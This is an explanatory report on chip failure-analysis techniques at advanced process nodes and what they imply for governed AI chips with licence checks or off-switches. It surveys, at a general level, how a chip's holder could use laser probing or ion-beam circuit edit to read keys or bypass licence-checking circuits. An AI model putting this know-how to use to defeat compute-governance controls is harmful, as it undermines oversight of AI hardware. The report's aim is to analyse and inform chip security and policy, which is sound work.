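# Why chip failure analysis keeps pace with the newest process nodes, and what that means for protecting governed AI chips

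## How chips are built and how their faults are found

Failure analysis is the work of finding where and why a chip is faulty. It starts with a failed electrical test and, if it succeeds, ends with a microscope image of the defect. Chipmakers depend on it most when a manufacturing process is new, because early chips fail often and for reasons nobody has seen before. Toolmakers therefore develop instruments that can locate, read and rewire circuits made with each new process.

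The same instruments can help someone extract a secret from a chip or disable one of its functions. This matters for proposals, many published since 2024, for AI chips that report on their own use or limit it. Such chips would have to keep doing so even when their owner wants them to stop. The small size of their circuits might provide some protection, but how much depends on what these instruments can still do at that scale.

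### The layers of a chip

A chip, or die, is a thin rectangle of silicon. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, measures 814 square millimetres and contains 80 billion transistors, all in a layer less than a micrometre deep at one face of the silicon. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a channel. In most 5 nm and 3 nm chips, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. The 2 nm generation uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of thin sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet.

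The manufacturer builds ten or more layers of metal wiring on top of the transistors, separated by insulation and connected by vertical plugs called vias. The lowest layers have the finest wires and connect neighbouring transistors. The wires get thicker in higher layers, and the top layers mostly carry power and long-distance signals. Conventional designs have only plain silicon beneath the transistors. It is several hundred micrometres thick in an unthinned die and serves mainly as a support.

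High-performance chips sit upside down in their packages, an arrangement called flip-chip mounting. The wiring faces the package and connects to it through thousands of tiny solder bumps, while the bare back of the silicon faces up towards the cooler. An analyst who removes the lid and thins the silicon therefore reaches the transistors before the wiring. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can also reach the transistors from behind. Much of modern failure analysis depends on this access from the back, which is why analysts worry about backside power delivery, a recent change that puts power wires there. AI chips often have several dies and stacks of memory in one package, so the analyst also has to prepare one of them without damaging the others.

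### Node names and real dimensions

Manufacturers sell each generation of their process, or process node, under a name such as 5 nm, N3 or 18A. Decades ago the number roughly matched a length on the chip, usually that of the gate, but it no longer matches any measured dimension. Engineers instead compare processes by gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, and metal pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires. In the finest layer, a wire is about half as wide as the metal pitch. The table gives approximate minimum pitches for two processes from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that manufactures most AI chips, and one from Intel.

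| Process | Class | Gate pitch | Finest metal pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5 | 5 nm | 51 nm | 28 nm |
| TSMC N3 | 3 nm | 45 nm | 23 nm |
| Intel 18A | 2 nm | 50 nm | 32 nm |

No dimension in the table is close to 5, 3 or 2 nanometres, and the wires in the 2 nm-class process are further apart than those in the 5 nm-class one. Intel could space them further apart because it moved the power wires to the back of the chip, which left more room on the front.

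Research devices have only slightly smaller gate pitches. Samsung's experimental stacked transistors, which place one type of transistor on top of the other, have a gate pitch of 42 nm, according to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). Intel's have a gate pitch of 45 nm. Manufacturers now gain much of their density by packing transistors into shorter rows and building upwards. For the analyst, the spacing across the surface has shrunk by less than a fifth since the 5 nm generation, while the structures have become taller and more enclosed.

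The features are still very small. TSMC's 2 nm test memory, in the same programme, stores 37.42 million bits per square millimetre. At that density, one bit, which takes six transistors, occupies a square about 160 nm on a side. A 256-bit cryptographic key would fit into roughly 7 square micrometres, or about one part in 120 million of the area of a die the size of the H100.

AI chips have tended to trail the newest node. Nvidia's H100, H200 and later Blackwell chips all use versions of TSMC's 5 nm-class process, which entered mass production in 2020. Nvidia moved to a 3 nm-class process for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, as Amazon did for Trainium3. AMD chose a 2 nm-class process for the computing dies of its MI450 series, which it scheduled for the second half of 2026. TSMC's next process, A16, combines gate-all-around transistors with backside power. The VLSI Symposium's programme lists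 AI among A16's intended uses and gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for the start of mass production. In December 2026 the newest designs are therefore reaching 2 nm, but the H200 and Blackwell, the chips at the centre of the export-control debate, are made on a process that analysts have worked on for six years.

### From a failed test to an image

Suppose an AI processor the size of the H100 returns wrong results for certain inputs. At first, the fault could be anywhere on the die, which covers about 800 square millimetres.

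Engineers first use software to narrow down where a fault could be. In a practice called design for test, designers build in circuits that link the chip's storage elements into long chains. A tester can load a chosen pattern of ones and zeros through these chains, run the chip briefly and shift the result back out. Diagnosis software then looks for a fault that would produce exactly the observed errors. *Efficient Fault Localization and Failure Analysis Techniques for Improving IC Yield* (Oberai and Yuan, 2018) lists the usual candidates: a signal stuck at one value, a broken wire, a short between two wires, a transistor that never switches, and a path that is too slow. If the software also has the chip's layout, it can rule out candidates that make no physical sense, such as a short between wires that never run near each other. This typically leaves a handful of wires, each perhaps tens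 or hundreds of micrometres long and spread over several layers.

Fault isolation comes next, with the chip powered and repeating the failing test. Engineers thin the silicon and observe the chip from the back. A leaking junction or a transistor stuck halfway between on and off gives off a faint infrared glow, which a sensitive camera can record. Engineers can also warm or excite one spot at a time with a laser to see whether the failure appears or disappears. Optical probing measures transistor activity from reflected laser light, and electron-beam probing measures voltages. When they work well, these methods narrow the fault to a patch about a micrometre across. At the H100's average density, a square micrometre holds about a hundred transistors.

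An engineer can learn little from the glowing spots without the chip's layout. Oberai and Yuan describe a commercial navigation program, Avalon, in which the engineer draws the spots onto the layout and the program ranks the wires that pass through them. A wire that crosses several spots is a strong suspect, because one broken wire can upset many transistors along its length.

The remaining steps destroy the chip. Technicians strip the metal away layer by layer, often with an ion beam, and check the exposed wires in an electron microscope, where a disconnected wire looks brighter or darker than its neighbours. They may then use nanoprobing, which means touching the terminals of single transistors with fine needles and measuring how each one switches. It is difficult to land several needles at once on structures this small, and the needles wear out. A successful measurement narrows the suspect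 region to one transistor or one via, about 50 nm across.

For the final image, the laboratory cuts a slice through that spot, less than 30 nm thick at advanced nodes, and puts it in a transmission electron microscope. The image may show a void in a via, a stray particle or a layer that did not form properly. The engineers compare it with the intended cross-section and report what they find to the factory. From the failed test to this image, the search narrows the suspect area by a factor of around 300 billion. Cutting in the wrong place usually destroys the evidence, so the fault has to be located accurately before the slice is made.

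Circuit edit differs from the other steps because it produces a chip that still runs. An engineer who suspects a particular connection can cut it with a focused ion beam, or deposit a new one, and repeat the test. Design teams use circuit edit mainly to test a correction on a real chip before they pay for a new set of masks, the patterned plates that print the circuit. Engineers also use the layout to plan the edit. The program that Oberai and Yuan describe shows the planned cut in three dimensions, so that the operator can avoid dense wiring underneath it, and simulates what the circuit will connect to afterwards.

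### Governed AI chips

A governed AI chip has built-in functions that report, verify or limit its use, and these must resist tampering by the chip's holder. The simplest example is a chip that stops working unless its licence is renewed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that works as a temporary password for a fixed amount of computation, such as a set number of operations. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence.

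The licensing exchange uses ordinary cryptography. The chip generates a random number, which the operator passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number with a private key that only it holds. The chip checks the signature using the matching public key stored in its circuits and, if the signature is valid, adds to its allowance. Because the number is new each time, the chip rejects old licences and licences issued for other chips.

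Proposals differ in where they put the check. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) would put it in firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the chip. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support this within a year, but warned that without hardware changes the system would be open to physical attack. His later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), moves the check into the silicon and repeats it in many separate blocks. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives figures of fewer than 40,000 transistors per block and perhaps 10,000 blocks per chip. That makes at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of those in an H100. An attacker would have to deal with many blocks, but Ansari points out that they lie exposed across the whole chip, with no single protective boundary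 around them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a third design, which does have such a boundary. It seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a small supervising processor, which could block the chip if it went, say, three months without an update. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside.

None of this exists as a product. Ansari says on-chip metering of computation, which usage-based licences rely on, still needs research and development and has no working prototypes. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more encouraging, noting that leading chips already contain many of the necessary parts. But it cautions that commercial versions are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms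 would need 18 months to four years to close the gap.

US law is heading towards something milder than licences. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, concerns the location of exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site audits, so an exporter might comply without adding any circuitry to the chip. The strictest option would have the chip answer location signals, or pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports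 that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it.

Reuters reported that Foster had earlier planned a bill that would also keep improperly licensed chips from booting, which comes close to the licence example. The Chip Security Act does not go that far. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a group that campaigns for it, says that the act rules out kill switches.

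By early December 2026 the act had not become law, but its chances looked good. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The same day, an advocate told Marketplace there was as high as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

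On November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

### Locating, reading and altering

The holder of a governed chip may be able to defeat it through a software flaw or with a stolen signing key. The holder can also try an invasive attack, which means opening the chip's package and reading or altering the circuit itself with failure-analysis tools. These tools need three separate abilities to keep pace with new processes, and a toolmaker can succeed at one while falling behind on another.

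Locating a circuit means finding the few transistors or wires that matter among billions. Failure analysts do this with test patterns, diagnosis software, infrared cameras and the chip's layout.

Reading a circuit's state means learning which ones and zeros it holds at a given moment. Optical and electron-beam probing do this while the chip is running. Nanoprobing gives a finer view of a single transistor, but it requires removing the layers above it, and the chip no longer runs. It therefore shows how the transistor behaves rather than what the chip was computing.

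Only circuit edit alters a circuit so that the chip still works afterwards. This is a harder standard than most failure analysis has to meet, because an engineer looking for a defect can destroy the sample. Someone who wants to use an unlicensed AI chip needs it to survive with nearly all of its 80 billion transistors working.

Whether reading or altering a chip matters more to an attacker depends on what the chip protects. In the licence design above, the chip holds only a public key, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it. To get free use of the chip, the attacker must change either the circuit that performs the licence check or the allowance that the check guards. A chip that proves its location or reports its workload, however, signs its reports with its own private key, and anyone who reads that key can forge the reports without altering the chip.

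## Why foundries must be able to debug a new process before selling it

A foundry earns money from a new process only once enough of the chips on each wafer work. A foundry that could not find the faults in its newest chips would struggle to sell them, so foundries have to invest in failure analysis tools while a process is still in development. This is the best reason to expect failure analysis to keep up with new nodes.

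### The arithmetic of yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. The simplest formula for it is Y = exp(−A·D), where A is the die's area and D is the defect density, which TechPowerUp describes as the average number of defects per unit of wafer area. So A·D is the average number of defects per die. If defects land at random and one is enough to ruin a die, the formula gives the chance that a die has none.

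An AI processor the size of the H100 covers about 8 square centimetres. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the average die has four defects, and only exp(−4), or about 2%, of the dies work. At 0.1 defects, about 45% work. A standard wafer holds roughly 60 dies of this size, so the improvement raises the number of good dies per wafer from one to 27. Defects reduce the yield of small chips much less, as the table shows.

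| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die with three quarters repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 82% |

The last column allows for redundancy. A large AI chip consists mostly of identical processing blocks, and its maker can switch off a faulty block and sell the chip with the rest active. Nvidia sells the H100 with no more than 132 of its 144 blocks active. If the blocks fill three quarters of a die and there are always enough spares, only the remaining 2 square centimetres must be free of defects. Redundancy can therefore make a process usable for large chips when it otherwise would not be. But the manufacturer still more than doubles its output by cutting defect density from 0.5 to 0.1, and spares help little against a design weakness that is repeated in every copy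 of a block.

The defect densities in the table are realistic. Mature processes have 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre, according to TechSpot. Intel's next process, 14A, reportedly had 0.5 in June 2026, with a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027 (Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch*).

To lower the defect density D, engineers have to know what causes the defects. Hundreds of manufacturing steps each contribute a little to D. A failed test may show that a signal is stuck, but the cause could be a void in a via, a residue left by cleaning or a badly aligned pattern, and each has a different remedy. A wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced factory, so a wrong guess can delay the work by that long.

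Defects are also getting harder to find. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology Advances Step Up To Sub-2nm Device Node Needs*, Jayant D'Souza of Siemens, which sells diagnosis software, says failures in gate-all-around transistors are subtler than earlier ones and each cycle of learning now costs much more. Matt Knowles of Synopsys, a competitor, describes a growing number of soft failures, which appear only at certain voltages or timings.

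The yield a company requires before it starts selling is partly a business decision. Intel has in the past aimed for a yield above 50% before increasing production, and it makes most of its profit on a chip only when the yield reaches roughly 70% to 80%. Both figures come from people who spoke to Reuters, whose August 2025 report appeared in CTech's *Intel’s ‘Hail Mary’ manufacturing push meets harsh reality*.

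### Intel's test of its own debuggers

Intel has been unusually open about the problem of debugging a new process because it had to solve that problem in public for PowerVia, its version of backside power delivery. The factory builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual, bonds a supporting wafer on top, turns everything over and polishes away nearly all of the original silicon. It then builds the power wiring on the exposed side, which leaves the transistors in the middle of the chip with metal above and below them. *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech* (Smith, 2023) explains that debugging tools lost their easy access to the transistors as a result.

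Intel planned to introduce PowerVia in 2024 with its 20A process, which would also bring its first gate-all-around transistors. Making two big changes at once was risky, and Intel had already suffered from an overambitious plan for its 10 nm process. It considered PowerVia the riskier change. According to AnandTech's *Blue Sky Creek*, Intel therefore created an interim process for PowerVia alone, so that it could still release chips with the new transistors and conventional power wiring if PowerVia fell behind. The interim process combined the proven fin transistors of its existing Intel 4 process with the wiring planned for 20A.

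The test chip, Blue Sky Creek, had two dies of 33.2 square millimetres each, with four small processor cores per die that Intel had designed for a laptop chip. Dies this small kept the yield problem manageable, since the formula gives a yield of 85% per die even at 0.5 defects per square centimetre. But the chip was complete enough to be a serious test for the debuggers, with 14 metal layers on the front, four on the back, and a final layer for connections.

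The design team also planted errors in the chip without telling the validation team. AnandTech reports that the validation team found all of them. Ben Sell, the Intel vice president responsible, said in Intel's own account that the company had to redevelop many techniques because the transistors were no longer accessible. He called debugging "probably the hardest thing to figure out".

Intel summed up the result as "acceptable debug times". It wrote in the abstract of its conference paper, which TechPowerUp's *Intel to Demonstrate PowerVia on E-Core Processor Built with Intel 4 Node* (2023) reproduces, that debugging succeeded with "slightly higher but acceptable throughput times". Debugging took longer than on a conventional chip, but not so much longer that Intel had to change its plans. Its engineers considered fault isolation important enough to report alongside transistor performance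 and reliability in a second paper, *Intel PowerVia Technology* (Hafez, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2023).

Hiding the errors made this a better test than a demonstration on known faults. Still, Intel both designed the test and judged the results, and the planted errors were only ones that somebody had thought of in advance. The test showed that Intel could debug a chip with power wiring on the back, but that chip used the older kind of transistor. Intel had yet to debug a chip that combined back-side power wiring with gate-all-around transistors.

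The manufacturing results were also good. SemiWiki, whose analyst received the papers before the conference, reported that the interim process's yield was following Intel 4's with a two-quarter delay.

### What became of 20A and 18A

Intel never used its 20A process for Arrow Lake, the processor it had planned to make with it. In September 2024, Intel announced that outside manufacturers would make most of Arrow Lake and that it would move engineers from 20A to the next process, 18A. Sell's *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A* presented this as a sign of success. It said that 20A had combined PowerVia and gate-all-around transistors for the first time, and that 18A had already reached a defect density below 0.40, so Intel no longer needed the intermediate step.

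But the following year, two people briefed on Intel's test data told Reuters that only around 5% of the Panther Lake laptop chips made on 18A had met their specifications in late 2024. One of the two said the figure had risen to around 10% by the summer of 2025. Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, disputed both numbers but did not provide his own.

HotHardware's *Intel's Alleged 18A Chip Manufacturing Struggles May Put Panther Lake Launch* pointed out that such yields do not fit the defect density Intel had announced. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives 5% only for a die of about 7.5 square centimetres, nearly the size of an H100, but Panther Lake is a small chip. The mismatch may be because the formula counts only dies ruined by random defects, while a die can also fail because it is too slow or uses too much power. One of the Reuters sources said that Intel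 could claim a higher yield if it included chips that missed some of their performance targets. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) reports that both kinds of yield were low and unpredictable in early 2025, when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive and considered keeping 18A for Intel's own products.

A chip that is merely too slow may have no single defect for a failure analysis engineer to find and photograph, because its transistors may all be slightly off. In March 2026, Zinsner said yield still varied widely from one wafer to the next.

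Intel eventually got 18A under control. In July 2026, according to TechSpot, the research firm BlueFin said that the process was in stable high-volume production, with a defect density probably near 0.1 per square centimetre. In November Tan put the yield at 70%, but *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) notes that he did not say which measure of yield he meant. At a density of 0.1, the formula would give a yield of about 90% for a die of 1 square centimetre, so either some chips were still failing for other reasons or the two figures do not measure the same thing.

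Tan also announced the first outside customer for 18A, which will use an improved version called 18A-P. Intel had begun making small trial batches of 18A-P in June. It is unclear whether this customer is really the first, because the Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel did not explain how the new agreement differed (Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*).

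Almost three and a half years passed between the publication of the Blue Sky Creek results and that announcement. Being able to find faults was clearly not enough to sell the process. Intel had shown in 2023 that it could debug its new power wiring, but in 2025, according to the Reuters sources, Panther Lake still had about three times too many defects for high-volume production. Intel also did not wait for the process to mature before using it for its own products. It began producing Panther Lake in late 2025, although it did not expect yields to reach the industry's usual level until 2027.

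Better fault isolation probably contributed to the recovery. In November 2025, 24 Intel engineers presented a new sequence of fault isolation methods for chips with both gate-all-around transistors and backside power. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sequence combines new probes, better sample preparation and improved electrical diagnosis, "enabling process yield improvement", but does not say how much it improved yields. Tan instead thanked PDF Solutions, which analyses manufacturing data, and KLA, which makes inspection equipment, for helping yields improve by 7% to 8% a month (quoted in Fintool, 2026).

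### How chipmakers and toolmakers work together

To develop a probe for a new transistor, a toolmaker needs to know what the transistor will look like and needs samples to test the probe on. Chipmakers need the probe before they start volume production. Both therefore have reasons to share plans years in advance, even though chipmakers normally guard the details of a new process closely.

In 2020, the Electronic Device Failure Analysis Society, part of the materials society ASM International, set up a committee to identify the field's main problems and possible solutions. The committee's work is now called the International Roadmap for Failure Analysis. In *International Roadmap for Failure Analysis* (Narang, 2025), the roadmap's chairman, who works at AMD, argues that failure analysis has become essential as processes shrink below 3 nm and packages become more complicated.

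More than 50 experts from over 30 companies, universities and research institutes contribute to the roadmap, according to the society's magazine, Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025). The roadmap's stated mission includes finding gaps in what analysts can do and persuading toolmakers and researchers to help fill them. Toolmakers recently joined its councils for the first time, but they had been involved before. Narang's predecessor as chairman, Keith Serrels, came from Hamamatsu, a Japanese maker of optical instruments for failure analysis.

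ASM International's *International Roadmap for Failure Analysis Session* (2026) describes the roadmap's work as an "annual industry-wide gap analysis". Participants met to discuss it in San Antonio on October 5, 2026, at ISTFA, the field's main conference. At the 2025 conference, the organisers planned for analysts to discuss the results of a survey of tool vendors.

The membership also shows that the tools have spread beyond the foundries. People from AMD and Nvidia lead some of the roadmap's councils, and people from Qualcomm and Google have done so in the past. None of these companies manufactures its own advanced chips, but when a chip fails, its designer has to find out whether the design or the manufacturing was at fault. The foundry knows how it made the chip but may not know how the chip should behave when it runs the customer's software. A toolmaker can therefore sell the same instrument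 to a foundry and several of its customers, which makes it easier to pay for developing the next one.

The tools do not always arrive early. Semiconductor Engineering says that suppliers of metrology tools, which measure wafers during production, must be a node or two ahead of current needs, but instruments for opening and probing finished chips may be further behind. In August 2025, when Intel was already making early Panther Lake chips, Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025) wrote that gate-all-around transistors and backside power were "pushing the limits of existing failure analysis methodologies". The society behind the magazine campaigns for investment in the field and so has an interest in stressing what is missing, but its members would have little use for a yearly list of gaps if every tool were ready in advance.

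Chipmakers can also design a chip to be easier to debug with existing tools. For example, a designer can leave space around an important wire or add a circuit that makes a signal easier to measure. The theme of ISTFA 2026 was "Design for Analysis", according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026).

### Only debuggable processes reach the market

The record of failure analysis tools on past nodes looks impressive partly because foundries sell only processes they can debug. If the tools were late for one process in three, foundries would delay, change or drop those processes, and outsiders would still see that every process on sale could be debugged. They might conclude that toolmakers always solve the problem in time, because they would not see the cases where the tools were late.

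Blue Sky Creek shows how this selection can work. Intel was prepared to leave PowerVia out of its new processes if development went badly, and debugging was among the biggest uncertainties. If the validation team had failed, customers might have received chips with gate-all-around transistors and ordinary power wiring, which analysts could have kept examining from the back. 20A is a weaker example. Intel abandoned it as a product, but Sell said this was because 18A was progressing well, and he did not mention any trouble with debugging.

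The selection argument weakens the case for relying on small circuits to protect a chip. Whether toolmakers reliably produce good tools or foundries hold back processes that the tools cannot handle, the chips that customers can buy come from processes that somebody knows how to debug. A designer looking for a process beyond all analysis would probably find that no foundry offers one.

However, a foundry can debug a process without being able to read or change every circuit made with it. It needs only enough analysis to raise the yield, and it can get much of the information it needs without touching the circuit.

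### What statistics can replace

Suppose 1,000 dies fail, and diagnosis software uses each die's test results to list five places where the fault might be. If a certain type of via appears on 600 of the lists, although its share of the layout would put it on only about 100, engineers can be fairly sure that something is wrong with that type of via, even if they cannot say which via failed in any particular die. Commercial software does a more careful version of this calculation, called root cause deconvolution, which looks for the mixture of causes that best explains all the lists together. Tomasz Brozek of PDF Solutions told Semiconductor Engineering that the method had found subtle random and process-related defects.

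Better electrical diagnosis also reduces the need for physical fault isolation, because the software gives analysts fewer suspects to check, according to an abstract in the International Test Conference's *ITC 2023* (2023). The abstract presents a way to estimate from the design alone how precise the diagnosis will be, so engineers can find weak points before the chip is made. The diagnostic data comes from circuits that belong to the maker and may be locked to an attacker.

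Foundries can also inspect a wafer before they have finished it. Before the upper wiring covers a contact, an electron microscope can reveal that a hidden void has disconnected it. The method is slow, so foundries use the layout to choose the contacts most likely to fail and check only those.

PDF Solutions and KLA, the two companies Tan thanked, work mainly on statistics and inspection. If his account is right, some of 18A's yield increase came from methods that give no access to a finished, working chip.

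Statistical analysis needs many failures, so it is less useful for the first few chips of a new design or for a single chip that a customer has returned. It also relies on the scan chains, the linked storage elements through which a tester reads results, and these fail too. Knowles says that perhaps 60% of failures are in the scan chains when production of a new process begins. That share used to fall to 20% or 30% as engineers fixed the early problems, but his customers report that chain failures now continue into mature production. The built-in test circuits are therefore least dependable in the early months, when the foundry knows least about its process.

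A statistical result may identify a type of via as the likely source of failures, but it does not show whether the via has a void, a crack or a layer of residue. Engineers need to know which defect to fix, so they have to locate at least a few examples, cut them open and look. The argument that tools must keep pace with new nodes is therefore very strong for locating and imaging faults.

The argument is weaker for tools that read the state of a running circuit. Foundries want these tools for soft failures and for rare faults that leave too few examples for statistical analysis. But an engineer can repeat a test millions of times and average the results. When the signals from several neighbouring transistors blur together, the engineer can often choose a test in which only one of them switches. A probe can therefore be good enough for debugging even if it cannot read one chosen bit among its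 neighbours.

Circuit edit is the ability a foundry could most easily do without. If ion beams could no longer reach the finest wires of a future process, engineers could still edit the larger wires above them, or order new masks to test a correction and wait several months for the chips. Products would be late and more expensive, but the foundry could keep improving its yield and selling wafers.

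## Three views on whether small circuits protect an AI chip

People who write about chip security disagree about whether small circuits protect a chip from its own holder. Some expect the newest processes to put circuits out of reach of failure analysis tools. Others think the tools will follow, because foundries cannot sell a process they cannot debug, so a new process gives at most a short lead. A third group thinks a good enough laboratory can attack almost any chip, and that what matters is the cost of attacking each one.

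Most of the evidence comes from older work on smart cards, programmable chips and stolen designs. Proposals for governed AI chips tend to mention feature size in passing, if at all.

### Small features as protection

Petrie makes the claim most directly in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which proposes spreading thousands of licence-checking blocks across a chip. He considers an attacker who uses a focused ion beam to bypass a block or fix it permanently in its licensed state. The first of his six countermeasures is the manufacturing process. AI chips use nodes that he gives as below 7 nm, where features are smaller than the resolution of the most common circuit-editing beams, which use gallium ions. This claim is fairly narrow, since it doesn't cover reading a circuit or editing one with the best tools.

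The other five countermeasures depend much less on the process, so a better ion beam would defeat only one of Petrie's six defences. An attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip. The security transistors would sit beside logic that the chip needs, so a slip could break the chip. Each block could keep several copies of its usage counter, and designers could put some blocks in places that are hard to reach, such as the logic layer of a memory stack. A conventional secure enclosure could also surround the chip.

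Petrie's main design stores only a public key, so it does not need small features to hide anything. He also suggests adding some blocks that use secret keys, in case quantum computers break the public-key method. An attacker could benefit from reading those keys, so he would give each block a different secret. He mainly wants to stop a covert, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He calls a state that attacks its chips openly the "ambitious" case.

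*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (Tan, Karri and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest argument that small circuits protect a chip's secrets from being read. The paper studies logic locking, which adds gates to a design so that the chip works correctly only with a secret key. This stops a dishonest foundry from selling extra copies. Critics had used a laser to read such a key from a 28 nm programmable chip. Tan and colleagues replied that the attack would be harder on the latest processes because the best optical tools resolve about 200 nm. At 7 nm and below, individual gates become very difficult to see, and the signals from a whole cluster merge into one spot that may be impossible to interpret.

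They add that the attacker must first find the key gates, without the failing test patterns that guide a test engineer. The designer of a locked chip can also choose a layout that makes the key hard to find, and could even use heavily doped silicon, which absorbs the infrared light the probe needs.

Tan and colleagues include both people who design logic locking and teams that try to break it. They support the claim about 7 nm with a calculation of optical resolution, not a measurement, and they acknowledge that others had already read the contents of 14 nm memory. They also say that separate anti-tamper measures should protect a chip in use, so they do not expect small features to provide all the protection either.

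*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues wrote after a workshop of security and policy researchers, says that smaller features, more metal layers and advanced packaging can make it harder for attackers to find and target a particular security circuit. It does not say that an attacker who had found the circuit would be unable to read or change it. Petrie is a co-author, so the paper is not fully independent support for his view.

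The report adds that the same complexity makes it harder for defenders to find a Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in the chip. It also warns that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper.

Semiconductor Engineering's *New Approaches To Limit Cyberattacks On Hardware* makes the related argument that the extra layers in stacked chips may hinder tampering and reverse engineering. If so, stacking could give a chip some protection whatever the size of its transistors.

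### Tools that follow the process

The opposite view comes from failure analysis. Boit, Helfmeier and Kerst warned in *Security Risks Posed by Modern IC Debug and Diagnosis Tools* (2013) that debugging tools could now interact with a working circuit "down to nano scale". The tools mostly use light, through the back of the chip. An ion beam can first thin the silicon there to less than a micrometre while the chip stays fully functional.

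Designers of secure chips had concentrated on protecting the front. Boit and Scholz (2016) wrote in *FA Tools and IC Security* that access through the back had bypassed this protection. They found it even more threatening that no metal wiring blocks the light from that side, so an attacker can compare all parts of the circuit on equal terms. If they are right, the extra metal layers that O'Gara and colleagues count as an obstacle do little against an optical attack on a conventional chip.

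In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020) directly challenged the argument that small circuits protect a chip. They varied a chip's supply voltage while scanning it with a laser, so the switched-on transistors stood out in the reflected light. From these snapshots they recovered a complete encryption key, even though the chip had split the key into random parts to protect it.

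They say that comparing the node with the optical resolution often misleads people into thinking small circuits are safe from probing. A failure analyst may need a clean signal from a single transistor, but an attacker only has to tell a stored 1 from a stored 0. A storage cell contains several transistors, which produce a different pattern for each value. The laser spot can cover more than one of them, as long as the two patterns still look different.

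Krachenfels and colleagues' own experiment does not show how small a process the method works on. They tested a 60 nm programmable chip, and the area they used to read each bit measured about 7 by 9 micrometres, far larger than their laser spot. For smaller processes, they cite an earlier attack on a 28 nm chip and failure analysts' use of optical probing at 10 nm. They also note that an attacker can rent the equipment from a laboratory, with an operator, for about $300 an hour.

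Lavdas, Rahman and colleagues at the University of Florida also warn of attacks through the back of a modern chip, which they call "an open backdoor", and they count logic locking among the protections at risk. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Security Risks Create Need For Stealthy Chips* goes further and says that chips become more vulnerable at each new node, partly because thinner chips give off light and electromagnetic radiation that sensors can pick up. If that is right, a smaller process could make some attacks easier even if probes and ion beams did not keep up with shrinking features.

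However, most published attacks are on much older chips. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks that deliberately cause errors in a chip, says lasers can still flip single bits despite shrinking nodes. But the experiments it cites used 350 nm, 90 nm and 45 nm chips, and the 45 nm chip already presented some limitations. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) lists ion-beam milling and optical probing as general threats that can read out logic and memory, but gives no demonstration on a recent process. University researchers may use older chips because they are cheaper and better documented, or the attacks may stop working on newer ones.

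The value of a short lead depends on how long a chip stays useful. The foundry already has adequate tools when the first chips ship, so the lead lasts only until attackers can buy or rent similar ones. O'Gara and colleagues assume an AI chip is in service for about three years, so a lead of two or three years would cover most of its working life. But the H200 and Blackwell use later refinements of the 5 nm process from 2020, so much of any lead had probably passed before Nvidia sold the first of them. The owner can do little about this later, because hardware flaws usually cannot be patched.

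### Small features as a cost

The smart card industry judges a chip's security largely by how much an attack would cost. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features in Integrated Circuits for Smart Cards* (2021) defines a secure chip as one free from unacceptable risk, so a secure chip can still carry some risk. If the only attack that works would cost hundreds of millions of euros, a certification authority can class the chip as extremely secure. The attacker also has to allow for the chance that an attack may fail for a long time or never succeed.

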